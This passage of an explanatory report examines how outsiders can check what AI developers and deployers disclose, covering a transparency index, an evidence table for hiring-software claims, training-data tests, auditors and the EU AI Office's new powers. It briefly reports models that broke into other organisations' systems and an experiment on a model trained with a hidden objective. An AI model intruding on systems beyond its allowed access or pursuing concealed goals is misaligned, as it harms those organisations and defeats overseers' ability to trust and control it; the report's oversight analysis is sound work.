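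Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped publishing some facts. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still came near the top. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies are most secretive about their training data, the computing power they use, and how people use their models and with what effects. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But the three highest scorers, including IBM, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documentation before they sign a contract, while people who use a chatbot at home don't have that bargaining power.

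The Index measures what companies say. A company gets the point for naming its main data sources even if the list is inaccurate, unless the researchers know it is wrong.

### Checking what organisations disclose

Suppose an employer tells applicants that software scores their interviews, that the software uses only their words, that it was trained on ratings by 60 people, that it doesn't favour men and that a recruiter makes the decision. An investigator would need different evidence to check each statement. The last row of the table adds a claim that the developer of a large language model might make.

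| Statement | Ordinary records | Tests of outputs | Study of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter makes the decision | Logs of scores and decisions | No help | No help |
| The software uses only words | The files that reach the model | The same words from different speakers should get the same score | Rarely needed |
| It learned from ratings by 60 people | Training records and payments to raters | No help | Little help |
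| It doesn't favour men | Results by gender | Change words that suggest gender and compare scores | May show whether the model infers gender |
| The developer removed dangerous knowledge | The method it used | May miss knowledge that the model still has | May reveal that the knowledge remains |

Ordinary records are enough to answer most of these questions. If recruiters advanced 98 of the 100 candidates above a cut-off score and 2 of the 100 below it, and never opened the videos of the rest, the score effectively determined who advanced. An explanation of the model's computations could not show this. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is a short time for a rejected applicant, who must first discover that software was involved and then find a lawyer.

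Records about training data matter even more, because outsiders have few other ways to check a claim about it. If a model reproduces several pages of a novel word for word, its developer almost certainly trained it on the novel or on long quotations from it. Failure to reproduce the text is only weak evidence that the novel wasn't used, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. Researchers have tried subtler tests, which look for passages that a model predicts unusually well and so may have been trained on. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that in most settings such tests did barely better than guessing.

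A well-chosen disclosure can make checking much easier. The EU template calls for developers to name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Website servers log their visitors, so a publisher who knows a crawler's name can check when it visited and request that it stay away, without access to the model or technical knowledge of AI. Mistral and some others left the name out, according to the lab's August review.

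Independent auditors can see more than the public but depend on what their clients give them. In New York, the employer or the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Academic researchers are more independent, but they can usually only read published documents and prompt a model. With that access, the Dublin researchers showed that summaries were missing or vague, but they would generally have needed the developer's files to show that a summary was false.

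Regulators can demand those files. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and says that some had not published the required summaries.

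The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents that the companies published voluntarily to be insufficient, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If it does, the AI Office could be the outside body that was missing when Anthropic's staff investigated their own models, because it can question the companies and punish them for misleading answers. The public would still depend on the AI Office to report what it learned.

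Interpretability research is most useful to such a regulator when a claim is about what a model has learned and the developer's records show only what it was taught. If a bank says that its model ignores gender, examining the model's internals could suggest which indirect clues to gender to test, such as a job title or a turn of phrase. The regulator should also ask for the training data, which every successful team had in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through technical means, including source code. That power may extend to examining a model's internals, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to do this.
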